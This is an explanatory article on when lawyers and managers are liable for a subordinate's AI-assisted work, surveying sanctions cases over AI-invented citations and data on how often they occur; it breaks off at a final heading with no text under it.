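# Supervisory liability for AI-assisted work: does holding managers accountable make the work safer?

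## What does it mean to hold a supervisor liable for AI-assisted work?

Supervisory liability is the personal legal or disciplinary responsibility of someone who has authority over another person's work and fails to oversee it properly. Lawyers and food distributors were subject to versions of it long before generative AI. It has become newly important with AI-assisted work, meaning work that an AI system partly produced and a person is responsible for. AI systems write fluent text that is sometimes false, and junior staff sometimes use them without telling anyone. Courts then have to decide what the person in charge should have done.

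Suppose an associate at a law firm uses an AI tool to research a brief. The tool makes up a court decision, with a plausible name and citation, and the associate files a brief that cites it. The partner in charge of the case has not read the brief. The judge looks for the decision and cannot find it.

Judge Mark Kearney (2026) ruled on a similar case in a Pennsylvania federal court, *Lifetime Well LLC v. ibspot.com Inc*, in which a motion contained at least eight false citations. A new law clerk at a New York firm had used AI to research the motion without the firm's knowledge. Yen-Yi Anderson, the firm's senior lawyer, signed it without checking the cases. So did Jeffrey Goldin, the local lawyer who had vouched for her because she was not a member of that court's bar. Anderson, who fired the clerk, must pay $4,000 to a nonprofit legal service provider, according to Bloomberg Law's *Two More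 Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026). Goldin pays nothing but must send the ruling and his new AI policy to a lawyers' group.

Saying that "the boss is liable" for AI-assisted work can refer to any of four legal arrangements, which apply to different people and allow different excuses.

### The employer pays for the employee's wrong

If the firm's client loses money because of the invented case, they can sue for professional negligence. Under *respondeat superior* (Latin for "let the master answer"), the firm then pays for the associate's negligence even if it did nothing wrong itself. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), part of an influential summary of US common law, limits the rule to torts (civil wrongs such as negligence) that employees commit within the scope of their employment. The doctrine goes back to seventeenth-century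 England, and according to the encyclopedia entry *Respondeat Superior*, its practical merit is that it gives the injured person a better chance of collecting damages.

The employer is usually a firm. A salaried manager who supervised the associate is not the employer, so *respondeat superior* has no effect on that manager unless the firm penalizes them.

An employer can defend itself by showing that the employee committed no tort or acted outside the scope of employment. Under the Restatement, employees are within scope when they do assigned work or anything else subject to the employer's control, and outside it when they pursue an independent course of conduct not meant to serve any purpose of the employer. Employer-Employee Law's *Section 23 Restatement (Second) of Agency* (2008) summarises an older version of the test, which required the employee to be doing the kind of work they were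 hired for, at roughly the authorised time and place, and at least partly to serve the employer. According to Justia's *CACI No. 3720. Scope of Employment*, some California courts instead ask whether the act was required by or incidental to the employee's duties, or whether the employer could reasonably have foreseen the misconduct.

Unauthorised use of AI can pass all of these tests. An associate who researches a brief with a forbidden chatbot is still researching the brief, during working hours and for the firm's benefit. The ban concerns how the associate does the job, and under the Restatement, the right to control how a job is done is what makes someone an employer. An associate who used the same chatbot to write contracts for a private side business would probably not pass. This reasoning applies the general test and does not rest on a ruling about AI, but a prohibited research tool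 seems no different from any other prohibited shortcut. *AI Accountability from the Outside In* (Petrin, 2026) notes that existing law reserves the role of employee for humans and legal entities, so the AI tool itself cannot fill it.

### The supervisor answers for poor oversight

The partner may also be personally at fault for supervising badly. For US lawyers, the main standard is Rule 5.1 of the professional conduct rules, which each state adopts in its own version. The Nebraska Judicial Branch's *§ 3-505.1. Responsibilities of a partner or supervisory lawyer* requires partners to make reasonable efforts to ensure that their firm has measures giving reasonable assurance that its lawyers follow the rules. A lawyer who directly supervises another must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the other lawyer follows them.

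Here, supervisors are liable only if they are at fault themselves. According to the official comments, apart from this rule and one other, a lawyer has no disciplinary liability for what a partner, associate or subordinate does. So an invented case in a brief does not prove a breach by the partner, although it may reveal one. The partner is responsible for the associate's violation itself only if he or she ordered it, knowingly approved it, or learned of it in time to limit the damage and did nothing. A partner who never read the brief did none of these things, so the remaining issue is whether it was reasonable not to read it. Under the comments, that depends on the firm. Informal supervision and periodic review are ordinarily enough for a small firm of experienced lawyers, while a large firm may need more elaborate measures. Courts can draw on the same standard when they impose their own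 penalties. The US District Court for the Northern District of California did so in *Hill v. Workday, Inc* (2026), when it fined a managing partner $1,001 over a brief he had not read.

### The signer cannot hand the duty on

A partner who signs a court filing takes on a personal duty to check it. Under *Rule 11. Signing Pleadings, Motions, and Other Papers* of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who presents a paper to a US federal court certifies, after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances, that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the paper's legal claims. This duty is non-delegable, meaning that it stays with the signer even when someone else does the task. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989) that the signer "cannot leave it to some trusted subordinate" to be satisfied that the paper is sound.

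Carelessness is enough for a violation, even without bad faith. The defence is that the signer personally made a reasonable inquiry. Anderson tried a version of this defence, arguing that she could reasonably expect a 2025 graduate of a nationally recognised law school to know better than to use AI recklessly, and that she had told the clerk to double-check every citation and had received assurances. She also pointed to a deadline of three business days. Kearney rejected the argument because Anderson had a duty to know what was in the document and would have found out by reviewing it. Her precautions might have helped her if the only charge had been poor supervision.

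The rules on who pays have changed over time. In *Pavelic*, a trial judge imposed a $100,000 sanction on a law firm for a forgery claim that its lawyers had not properly investigated, and the Supreme Court held that Rule 11 allowed sanctions against only the individual signer. The rule's drafters reversed this in 1993, so a firm now shares responsibility with its lawyer except in unusual circumstances. The drafters explained that a firm has 21 days to withdraw a bad paper after its opponent threatens to ask for sanctions. That reasoning is weaker when the judge raises the matter unprompted, as happened in *Lifetime Well*, where Kearney penalised Anderson but not her firm.

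### The senior officer answers for the power to prevent harm

Some statutes go further and can make senior managers criminally liable because of the authority they hold. US lawyers call this the responsible corporate officer doctrine, and the leading case is the US Supreme Court's *United States v. Park* (1975).

John Park was president of Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees and 874 shops. In 1970 the US Food and Drug Administration wrote to him about unsanitary conditions in the company's Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971 its inspectors found extensive signs of rats and mice in the Baltimore warehouse, and in March 1972 they found some of the food there was still contaminated. Park testified that he had assigned sanitation to "dependable subordinates" and did not believe he could have done anything more constructive. The jury convicted him on all five counts, and the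 trial court fined him $50 for each.

The Supreme Court upheld the conviction. Prosecutors had to show that Park's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that he failed to do so. His title of president was not enough by itself, but prosecutors did not need to show that he knew he was doing anything wrong. Officers can also argue that they were powerless to prevent a violation, because the food and drug statute does not require what is objectively impossible. They must offer some evidence of this, and the prosecution must then still prove their guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, including that they had the power to prevent the violation.

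Park's lawyer had stressed the size of the company. The Court replied that even if nobody could control daily conditions in 874 shops, that did not mean Park was unable to fix basic sanitation in 16 warehouses. The letter about Philadelphia also weakened his defense, because it had put him on notice that his system of delegation was not working.

This liability still involves some fault, since the Court found "some measure of blameworthiness" in the idea of a responsible relationship to the violation. Justice Potter Stewart, dissenting with two colleagues, accepted the majority's standard, which he called "the language of negligence". He objected that the trial judge had never explained that standard to the jurors, who were in effect told to convict Park if they thought him responsible.

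The doctrine applies under particular statutes that protect the public, and none of them covers a false citation in a brief. But if a food company's warehouse staff let an AI system schedule pest inspections and the system skipped a building for months, then under the reasoning in *Park*, an executive's liability would depend on whether the executive had the power to correct the schedule and failed to use it. Not knowing that the staff used AI would be a poor defence.

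| Form | Who pays | Is fault needed? | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Respondeat superior* | The employer | The employee's, but not the employer's | No tort, or the employee acted outside the scope of employment |
| Liability for poor oversight | The supervisor, in *Hill*, by a fine | Yes, the supervisor's own | The supervisor made reasonable efforts |
| Non-delegable duty of the signer | The signer, and normally the firm as well | Yes, but carelessness is enough | The signer personally made a reasonable inquiry |
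| Responsible corporate officer | The officer, by a fine or prison | No awareness of wrongdoing, but a failure to use the power to prevent or correct | The officer was powerless |

Several of these forms of liability can apply at once, and the partner's failure to read the brief matters differently under each. It doesn't affect whether the firm must compensate the client. In a disciplinary case about supervision, it is evidence, perhaps strong, that the partner supervised poorly. If the partner signed the brief, failing to read it is almost enough on its own to establish liability.

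### Accountability, automation bias and complacency

Accountability is broader than any of these forms of liability. It is the expectation of having to justify one's conduct to someone who can reward or penalise it. A partner is accountable to clients who may leave, and an associate is accountable to partners who decide on promotion. The clerk in *Lifetime Well* lost their job even though the judge had not sanctioned them.

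Automation bias is a psychological term for the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking other evidence. It can lead to an error of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, as the associate does by citing the invented case. It can also lead to an error of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when an associate runs the brief through citation-checking software, sees no warning and files it with the invented case still there.

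Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of a machine that is usually right. For example, after a few months of good citations, an associate stops opening the cases. Complacency overlaps in practice with automation bias, which concerns what a person relies on when making a decision rather than how closely they watch the machine.

Both terms describe the person using the AI. The partner who never read the brief was trusting a colleague, not a machine, and may not have known that AI was involved. Evidence about how people check AI output therefore does not automatically apply to their managers, whose mistake may be to trust the wrong person or to have no system for finding out what that person did.

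### From liability to fewer errors

Holding supervisors liable makes AI-assisted work safer only if three things happen. Liability must change what supervisors do. That change must affect how subordinates use AI or which errors someone catches before the work goes out. The result must be fewer harmful errors.

Judges argued over a similar chain of reasoning well before AI. In the *Pavelic* litigation, the appeals court reasoned that making law firms liable would create "strong incentives for internal monitoring", that more monitoring would improve lawyers' inquiries before filing, and that fewer baseless claims would follow. Scalia was unconvinced, though he said only that it was "at least arguable" that pressure on the individual signer would achieve more. Justice Thurgood Marshall, in dissent, thought that sanctioning the firm would sometimes deter best and wanted to let trial judges choose.

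Liability may exist on paper without changing what supervisors do. A supervisor who does not expect a penalty has little reason to change anything. When the rule-makers strengthened Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure in 1983, they conceded in their notes that the earlier version had not been effective in deterring abuses. They described confusion about what the rule required and reluctance among judges to impose sanctions.

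Holding supervisors liable may change how they supervise without changing the work. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, an Alabama case that the US District Court for the Northern District of California recounts, a large firm already had AI policies and training, and false citations still reached the court. The two lawyers in *Lifetime Well* show that the kind of change can matter a great deal. Anderson's firm adopted a zero-tolerance AI policy with immediate dismissal. Goldin now requires drafts from her firm at least 48 hours before the deadline, with copies of every authority they cite. Goldin's rule puts the cited authorities in front of a second reader whether or not anyone admits to using AI. Anderson's policy depends on staff obeying it, and it gives a clerk who is inclined to use AI secretly a stronger reason to hide it.

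Better checking may still not reduce the errors that do harm. A partner who confirms that every cited case exists will catch invented ones. But the problems Kearney listed included decisions that did not support the point in question, decisions from the wrong jurisdiction and inaccurate quotations, which a reader can find only by reading the cases. A firm might also give up AI. That would eliminate its AI errors, but whether its work became safer would depend on how many mistakes its lawyers made without AI.

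## What must a supervising lawyer do when a subordinate uses AI?

American judges have mostly answered this question with rules that are older than generative AI. In December 2025 an advisory committee to New York's courts considered invented citations and concluded that the existing rules were sufficient, as Justice Linda Kevins (2026) recounts in *Cassata v Michael Macrina Architect, P.C.* The committee relied on the certification that comes with a signature, which covers the signer. A supervisor's duty is harder to define because the supervision rules require only reasonable efforts, and judges have had to decide what is reasonable when an associate uses a chatbot.

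### What the conduct rules require

Rule 5.1 has three main paragraphs, and a supervisor can break one while complying with the others.

The people who run the firm can breach paragraph (a), on firm-wide measures, before anyone has made a mistake. For example, a managing partner could already be in breach if they have never decided which AI tools staff may use or who is responsible for checking citations before a filing.

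Paragraph (b) covers direct supervision of a particular lawyer's work. Even with a good firm-wide policy in place, a disciplinary panel would want to know whether the partner told the associate which tools the firm allowed, asked whether she had used one, or opened any of the decisions she cited.

Under paragraph (c), a supervisor who learns of a violation in time to limit the harm but fails to act is also responsible for it. For example, if opposing counsel writes to the partner that a case cited in a brief does not exist, and the partner leaves the brief on file until the judge notices, the partner has also committed a violation.

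In California, a partner who doesn't know of the conduct isn't responsible for it under paragraph (c). New York's version of the rule, which Kevins sets out in her ruling, is stricter. It also covers partners and supervisors who should have known of the conduct in time to do something about it. It makes the firm itself responsible for supervision too, and lists factors that determine how much supervision is enough, including the subordinate's experience, the amount of work in the case and the likelihood of ethical problems. The difference between the states matters most when an associate hides their use of AI. A California partner who never asked is responsible only for poor supervision. A New York partner may also be responsible for the associate's false citation if a reasonable supervisor would have found out.

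Rule 5.3 gives lawyers parallel duties to supervise staff who are not lawyers, such as paralegals. These staff often do the research, and they have no law licence to lose. In *Mezu v. Mezu*, a 2025 Maryland appeal that Kevins lists in a chart of earlier rulings, a non-lawyer clerk used ChatGPT and several research services without understanding that this counted as using AI. The lawyer left the drafting and checking to the clerk, and admitted to not usually reading the cases cited to the court. The judges referred the lawyer to the disciplinary authorities.

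Another appeals court was more lenient in 2026 with Daniel Pallen, a Pennsylvania lawyer who had submitted a brief that a non-lawyer prepared. Legal Newsline reports that two judges reprimanded him without a fine, while a third wanted a tougher punishment. The majority chose a reprimand because their court had not yet warned lawyers about unverified AI research, according to the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* (2026). Lawyers in later cases will find it harder to rely on that lack of warning.

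The American Bar Association, which drafts the model rules that states adapt, applied both rules to AI in its Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024. Its ethics committee wrote that managers must set clear policies on permitted uses of generative AI. Supervisors must make reasonable efforts to ensure that lawyers and other staff meet their professional duties when they use the tools, and must have staff trained in the tools' uses and risks. The committee also applied its earlier advice on outside services to AI vendors, so a lawyer should check a vendor's reliability and how it handles confidential information before relying on it. The committee did not specify how much checking of the AI's work is enough, because that depends on the tool and the task. The opinion is advisory, and judges can require more.

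New York's courts have since added Part 161, which took effect on 1 June 2026 and allows lawyers to use AI to prepare court papers without disclosing it. It includes a model rule, which individual judges may adopt, requiring lawyers who use AI to review each submission carefully and independently verify that it contains no fictitious material. The New York State Bar Association describes the model rule as applying to lawyers who use the tools, so a supervisor who doesn't use them is still governed by Rule 5.1.

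### *Hill v. Workday*

On 28 April 2026, Magistrate Judge Peter Kang of the US District Court for the Northern District of California sanctioned Lenden Webb, the owner of a small California firm, over a brief that an associate had written and signed. According to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* (2026), the case appears to be rare because Kang punished Webb mainly for failing to oversee someone else.

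Webb's firm represented Anthony Hill, a former in-house lawyer at the software company Workday, in his discrimination suit against the company. In July 2025 the associate, Katherine Cervantes, signed a joint letter brief about a dispute over discovery, the stage at which the parties exchange evidence. The brief cited one case that did not exist and misrepresented another. The signature block also named Webb as counsel of record, a lawyer officially listed as acting for the client. He had neither helped write the brief nor read it.

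Kang ordered Hill's lawyers to explain the false citation. Cervantes responded the same day and attended the hearing in August, but Webb did neither. He had a deposition in Fresno on the day of the hearing, and he later told the judge he had not thought the order was directed at him because he had not researched or drafted the brief. In September Kang ordered him to describe how he had supervised Cervantes. Webb did not reply until late October, after a further order threatened sanctions. He said he had not received the September order, and Kang accepted this.

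At a hearing in November, Webb admitted that he had neither checked the brief nor supervised Cervantes's use of CoCounsel, an AI tool from the legal database Westlaw. He expressed confidence in Cervantes, whom he had trained himself and who had worked with him for seven years, through trials and arbitrations. Webb had read the vendor's disclaimer about the tool's accuracy, but he stressed that a sales representative had told him there was "no way" it could produce hallucinations.

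He also called the false citation a "single and isolated event". Kang replied that many bad acts are worse than one, but this does not excuse a single bad act. A judge could not manage a large caseload if every lawyer were allowed one fake case.

Kang could not use Rule 11 because it excludes discovery motions. He relied instead on the court's local rules, which require lawyers to follow California's professional conduct rules, and on its inherent power to discipline the lawyers who appear before it. This allowed a judge to enforce Rule 5.1 during a lawsuit, although state bars normally enforce it.

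Under Kang's strict reading of the rule, a supervising lawyer should at least read and understand every pleading and check its citations. Nebraska's official comments are more lenient toward small firms of experienced lawyers. A partner at such a firm might reasonably have thought that seven years of good work from an associate justified reading only some of her briefs. Kang's standard may partly reflect Webb's role as counsel of record, which gave him his own duty to the court for papers filed under his name. Kang did not separate that duty from Webb's duty as a supervisor, so the ruling is weaker authority against a manager who has no part in the case.

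After the error, Webb took courses, flew ten of his staff to a legal technology conference in Boston, and started weekly training sessions. The firm began using Clearbrief, a citation-checking program, and he told staff to read every case they cited, but he left the checking to them. Kang gave him credit for the changes, though he noted "with some lingering concern" that Webb had described no new procedure for checking citations himself.

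The court aimed the sanctions partly at that gap. Webb had to pay the $1,001 fine himself rather than through the firm. He had to take four hours of in-person classes, half on supervising junior staff and half on the ethical use of AI, and share the course materials with his staff. He also had to send the order, with his own explanations, to every lawyer and paralegal at the firm.

### Which excuses judges accept

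Kang took part of his reasoning from *Mattox v. Product Innovations Research*, which a federal judge in Oklahoma decided in October 2025. Eleven filings in that case, prepared with ChatGPT, contained 31 false cases, false quotations and unsupported legal claims. The judge considered three things:

1. Whether a human being had checked every cited authority against a primary legal source before filing.
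2. Whether the lawyers promptly disclosed the use of AI and corrected the record once they knew of the errors.
3. Whether supervisors exercised oversight, and whether the firm had safeguards to prevent a recurrence.

The judge looked beyond the drafter to the firm's culture, and wrote that the absence of a policy "does not immunize it; it implicates it". He sanctioned three supervising lawyers, who had not read the filings and had no policy on AI use by outside lawyers working with them. The fines ranged from $1,000 to $3,000, with the largest for the drafter. A lawyer who had referred the case, but neither drafted nor signed the filings, was fined $2,000.

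The most common excuse supervisors have offered in these cases is that they trusted a capable colleague, and it has rarely worked. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, the 2025 Alabama case, William Lunsford was a partner and led a practice group. His name appeared on two motions that contained five bad citations between them, and he had checked none of them. He also tried to avoid attending the hearing. When he did apologise, the judge remarked on "how very little work he personally puts in" to ensure that his team's motions are truthful. She publicly reprimanded him, disqualified him from the case, reported him to the state bar and ordered him to give her ruling to clients, opponents and judges in his other cases. One of the lawyers she released without a sanction had neither drafted the motions nor held a supervisory role.

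A Wyoming judge, Kelly Rankin, dealt with the same excuse in *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, also in 2025. Rankin reasoned that making no inquiry cannot be reasonable, even for someone relying on an experienced lawyer. Rankin found the supervising lawyer, T. Michael Morgan, at fault, but less so than the drafter who used the AI tool. Morgan paid $1,000, while the drafter paid $3,000 and lost his permission to appear in the case, according to LegalTech Monitor's *Federal Judge Sanctions Morgan & Morgan Attorneys for AI-Generated Fake Cases* (2025).

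A court has also faulted a supervisor for not understanding AI. In *Cassata*, a case about a house that collapsed during construction, an associate who had finished law school in 2023 filed a brief for the architect that cited two nonexistent cases. She said she had copied the material from another lawyer's brief on Westlaw and denied using AI, but Kevins was not convinced. Her supervisor, Thomas Fleming, told the court that he thought the firm had recently acquired the AI version of Westlaw, but that he did not "really know how to use any AI stuff". Kevins held that a lawyer in that position could not properly supervise an associate's use of the tool.

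This demand differs from Kang's. A supervisor who knows nothing about AI could read a brief and check each of its citations, but might still fall short on Kevins's reasoning. Her view has some merit, because a supervisor who does not know how a tool fails may not know what to check. Webb would have had better grounds to doubt his sales representative if he had known of a 2024 Stanford study, cited by Kevins, which found that an earlier Westlaw AI product hallucinated in 33% of its responses. But a supervisor who opens every cited case will find an invented one whatever tool produced it.

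Fleming also failed to supervise after the error came to light. He and another senior lawyer revised the associate's letter to the court, which apologised for "citation inaccuracies" but did not admit that she had copied the brief or that some of the cases did not exist. Kevins treated this as a second breach of Rule 5.1. She fined Fleming and the associate $1,000 each and struck out the brief.

Some supervisors had arranged for someone else to check the work. In *Mavy v. Commissioner of Social Security Administration*, a 2025 Arizona case, a lawyer signed a brief that a contract lawyer had drafted. She blamed the contractor and the junior lawyer who was meant to supervise the contractor. The judge held that she could not delegate her duty as signer, according to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Another Week, Another AI Hallucination Sanction*. The judge later vacated part of the ruling on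 other grounds. In an Indiana case that Kang cites, a lawyer admitted that he had not had time to review his paralegal's draft carefully, and the court sanctioned him too.

A ban on AI does not excuse a supervisor who signs a filing without reading it. In February 2026, the US District Court for the District of Kansas found that all five lawyers for the company Lexos had violated Rule 11 by signing papers with fabricated citations. Supreme Today's *Fed. R. Civ. P. 11 Sanctions for Generative AI Misuse* reports that three of them came from a firm with a strict policy against using AI for court filings, and that its managing partner had signed without reviewing the documents. A lawyer working alongside them had used AI, and they said they had not known. The most junior of the five received only an admonishment. SC Lawyers Weekly reports that the judge thought his supervisors had put him in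 a difficult position, since they had neither expected nor told him to check a colleague's work.

Local counsel, such as Jeffrey Goldin in *Lifetime Well*, are harder to classify as supervisors. Their names appear on the filings, but they usually have little authority over the firm that does the work. In November 2026 a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules over AI-generated citations, but imposed sanctions of $3,000 on only two. The third was local counsel, who said he had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

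Other judges have been less forgiving. The local lawyers in *Wadsworth* and the Lexos case each paid $1,000. In *Mattox* the judge told local counsel that a name on the docket had given the pleadings undeserved legitimacy. In an Oregon case that the New York State Bar Association describes, local counsel had to pay 15% of the other side's $95,000 legal bill. Lateness is not a reliable excuse either, since it did not save Yen-Yi Anderson, the senior lawyer in *Lifetime Well*. The combination of little time, little control and an immediate acceptance of blame seems to have helped the Delaware lawyer, though another judge could well have fined him.

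### Leaders who are not on the case

All the American supervisors described so far were also lawyers on the case, so judges could easily hold them responsible. These rulings therefore establish less about managers higher up. England's High Court addressed those managers directly in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* in June 2025.

The judges, led by Dame Victoria Sharp, heard two matters together. In one, a junior barrister had cited five cases that did not exist in a housing claim against a London council. In the other, a solicitor had relied on his client's legal research, and 18 of the 45 cases he cited did not exist. The court referred both lawyers to their regulators. It also raised questions for the barrister's regulator about the people who had trained and supervised her and allocated her work.

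The judges thought that published guidance on AI alone was not enough. They called for "practical and effective measures" from those with leadership responsibilities in the profession, such as heads of chambers and managing partners. These measures must ensure that everyone providing legal services understands and follows their duties when using AI. The judges warned that in future hearings of this kind, the court would inquire whether leaders had met those responsibilities.

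Chambers are groups of self-employed barristers who share premises and staff. The head does not employ the other members and would not normally read their papers, so Kang's minimum of reading every pleading would make little sense there. *Ayinde* is closer to paragraph (a) of Rule 5.1, since it requires a system and leaves the checking to the individual lawyer. The judges did not specify what the system should contain, and they did not punish any head of chambers or managing partner in that ruling.

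### Does a policy protect the firm?

In the American rulings, judges largely agree on what an individual supervisor must do. A supervisor whose name is on a filing must make sure that somebody has opened every cited case and confirmed that it supports the argument, and the stricter judges expect the supervisor to do this personally. Supervisors must also tell staff how they may use AI and train them to use it. Once someone reports an error, the supervisor must recheck the sources, correct every mistake and tell the court plainly what happened. Judges disagree on whether a firm that has already adopted a policy should also pay.

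The strongest ruling for such firms comes from *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees in Delaware's Court of Chancery. Richard Rollo, a partner at Richards, Layton & Finger, headed the firm's subcommittee on AI. For help with a brief, he turned to Perplexity Enterprise, an AI-based search product. He was running the firm's trial of it, and the firm had not approved it for general use. He gave the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal and filed the brief without verifying the authorities himself. When the other side pointed out that the brief contained fabricated quotations, he filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases.

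The court's own Rule 11, like the federal one, makes the firm share responsibility except in exceptional circumstances. In July 2026, in *Leiske v. Kidd*, Vice Chancellor Lori Will ordered the firm to explain why it should not share responsibility. She asked for its written AI policies from the time of the brief, an account of how it had communicated them to Rollo, and its procedures for keeping future filings accurate.

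In November Will spared the firm because she considered its safeguards exceptional circumstances. The firm's policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output for accuracy, and more than 200 employees had completed AI ethics training before Rollo filed the brief, according to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, a column on AI failures by Markus Brinsa. Rollo had to pay $2,500 himself. Will did not order him to take a course because he had already completed several and helped to lead the firm's own training.

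Rollo was the one who used the AI, so the ruling is about a firm's responsibility for a partner, not a supervisor's failure to oversee a subordinate. *Johnson v. Dunn* involved both. The firm there had an AI policy, training and an AI committee, and it planned more training after the false citations came to light. The penalties that Kevins lists from the case all fell on individual lawyers. The firm's precautions may even have made things worse for Lunsford, since the judge thought a fine would be insufficient partly because the errors had occurred despite them.

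A firm can also earn leniency by what it does after the error. The ABA Journal's *BigLaw firm won't be sanctioned for hallucinated cases after paying attorney fees* reports that in 2025 a bankruptcy judge in Alabama reprimanded a lawyer at Gordon Rees Scully Mansukhani but declined to sanction the firm. The firm had paid more than $55,000 towards other parties' legal fees, investigated the lawyer's other filings, arranged supervision in her cases and adopted a cite-checking policy, according to the order as quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2025). The payment was far larger than most of the fines in these cases.

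In *Cassata*, by contrast, the firm had to pay $8,000 of the opponent's legal costs. Fleming argued that any use of AI by the associate would have violated the firm's employee handbook. Kevins found that the handbook had provisions on using AI but none against copying another lawyer's brief that contained material invented by AI, which is what the associate said she had done. Fleming conceded that this might be a gap in the policy.

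The New York State Bar Association recounts *Billups v. Louisville Municipal School District*, a Mississippi case in which an associate and her two supervisors had all attended a course on the ethics of AI. After the firm learned of a memo with false citations, it restricted AI use to a single program. The associate broke that policy and turned out to have drafted at least ten filings containing hallucinations. The judge disqualified all three lawyers and ordered the firm to conduct an internal audit and report back. The ABA Journal's *Lawyer, law firm sanctioned for citing fake case in lead poisoning lawsuit* reports that an Illinois judge ordered the firm Goldberg Segalla to pay $49,500 over a fake citation, nearly five times what the lawyer who signed the motion had to pay.

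| Case | The firm's safeguards before the ruling | Result for the firm | Result for the senior lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mattox* | No policy on AI use by associated lawyers | Shared $23,423.90 in legal fees with another firm | Fines for three supervisors |
| *Johnson v. Dunn* | AI policy, committee and training | No penalty | Reprimanded and disqualified |
| *Cassata* | AI provisions in the handbook | $8,000 in legal costs | $1,000 fine |
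| *Billups* | Ethics course, then a policy restricting AI | Internal audit | Two supervisors disqualified |
| *Leiske* | Policy requiring expert review, and training | No penalty | $2,500, paid personally |

The rulings conflict partly because the judges applied different law. Will applied a rule with a written exception. Kevins applied New York's version of Rule 5.1, which gives the firm its own duty to supervise, so she could find the firm at fault directly. They also judged the policies differently. Will gave weight to what the firm had required and how many people it had trained, while Kevins compared the policy with the error and found that it did not address how the error might have happened.

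Will's approach may be hard to sustain. The firms in *Johnson*, *Cassata* and the Lexos case all had AI policies, and a policy is hard to call an exceptional circumstance if most firms have one. The policy in *Leiske* was better than most because it required an experienced lawyer to review the output, yet the chair of the AI subcommittee did not review it and nobody stopped the filing. A stricter judge could require the firm to show that it had enforced its policy, for example by regularly checking a sample of briefs before they were filed. The firm in *Billups* did not have to review its own work until a court ordered it to.

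## Have sanctions made lawyers check AI output more carefully?

Some lawyers and firms have adopted stricter checks after a sanction, but there is no good measurement of whether court filings became more accurate as a result. Most of the public argument relies on counts of court decisions about AI-invented material. These counts measure how often judges deal with the problem, not how often lawyers fail to check.

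### How many cases there are

Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, keeps the most widely used list, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It includes decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI, usually a fake citation, and a few in which someone alleged AI use but the court did not confirm it. A filing therefore enters the list only if somebody notices the problem, a judge writes about it and Charlotin finds the decision.

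The list had 129 cases in about May 2025, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*. It had 1,455 a year later. Robert (2026) reports 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026 in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

A running total can only go up, but the number of new cases per quarter seems to be falling. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. The recent figures will probably rise, because Charlotin often finds decisions late. His total grew by about 150 between 10 October and 23 November, more than he had recorded for the whole fourth quarter. The third quarter would need another 86 cases to match the first.

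Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded the list in October and counted 1,492 American cases. People representing themselves accounted for 885 and lawyers for 587. Only the lawyers' cases are relevant here, because a sanction against a law firm's partner has little bearing on someone who has no lawyer. Those cases rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

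Charlotin's list records the type of party, the tool and the outcome, but not whether the person penalised wrote the filing or supervised the writer, so counting the penalised supervisors would require reading the orders. Vaquill found 116 lawyers' cases marked as involving a professional sanction and 158 with a sum of money attached, the median being $3,000. Bloomberg Law described *Hill v. Workday* as apparently rare, which suggests that few supervisors have been punished mainly for poor oversight.

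### What the count leaves out

The number of recorded cases depends on how many filings lawyers prepare with AI, how often the AI invents something, how often the lawyer misses it, and how often a court notices and writes about it. Sanctions are meant to reduce how often lawyers miss inventions, but the other three factors can change at the same time and hide the effect.

Here is an example with made-up numbers:

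| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filings prepared with AI | 10,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Drafts in which the AI invents a case | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Share of those that the lawyer misses | 20% | 10% | 15% |
| Filings with an invented case | 200 | 200 | 150 |
| Share of those that a court writes about | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Recorded cases | 50 | 100 | 75 |

Suppose that between the first year and the second, lawyers become twice as good at catching errors, and the share of AI-assisted filings with an invented case halves from 2% to 1%. Recorded cases still double, because lawyers use AI twice as much and courts notice twice the share of errors. In the third year, recorded cases fall even though lawyers have become more careless, because the AI makes fewer errors.

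AI use has certainly grown, although nobody knows by how much. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, who are mostly law students working at firms, said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the complaints researchers examined from Santa Clara County in 2026, up from almost none in 2022. But one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings.

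There is less agreement about whether the tools have improved. Charlotin mainly credits better AI for the recent fall in cases. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, are more pessimistic. They gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT's free default model and checked more than 8,000 citations. The share of invented or mismatched citations fell from around 25% in early models to 1.23% in a mid-2024 model, then rose to 6.57% in GPT-5.1, from late 2025. The newer models also cited more cases per document. These results do not contradict Charlotin, because the data end before the fall in cases began and exclude the paid tools that many firms use.

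Liu and colleagues also found more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, with the number growing each year. They took this as evidence that sanctions don't make lawyers more careful, but the example above shows why that doesn't follow. For the same reason, the fall in 2026 is not evidence that sanctions have started to work.

### Lawyers who did it again

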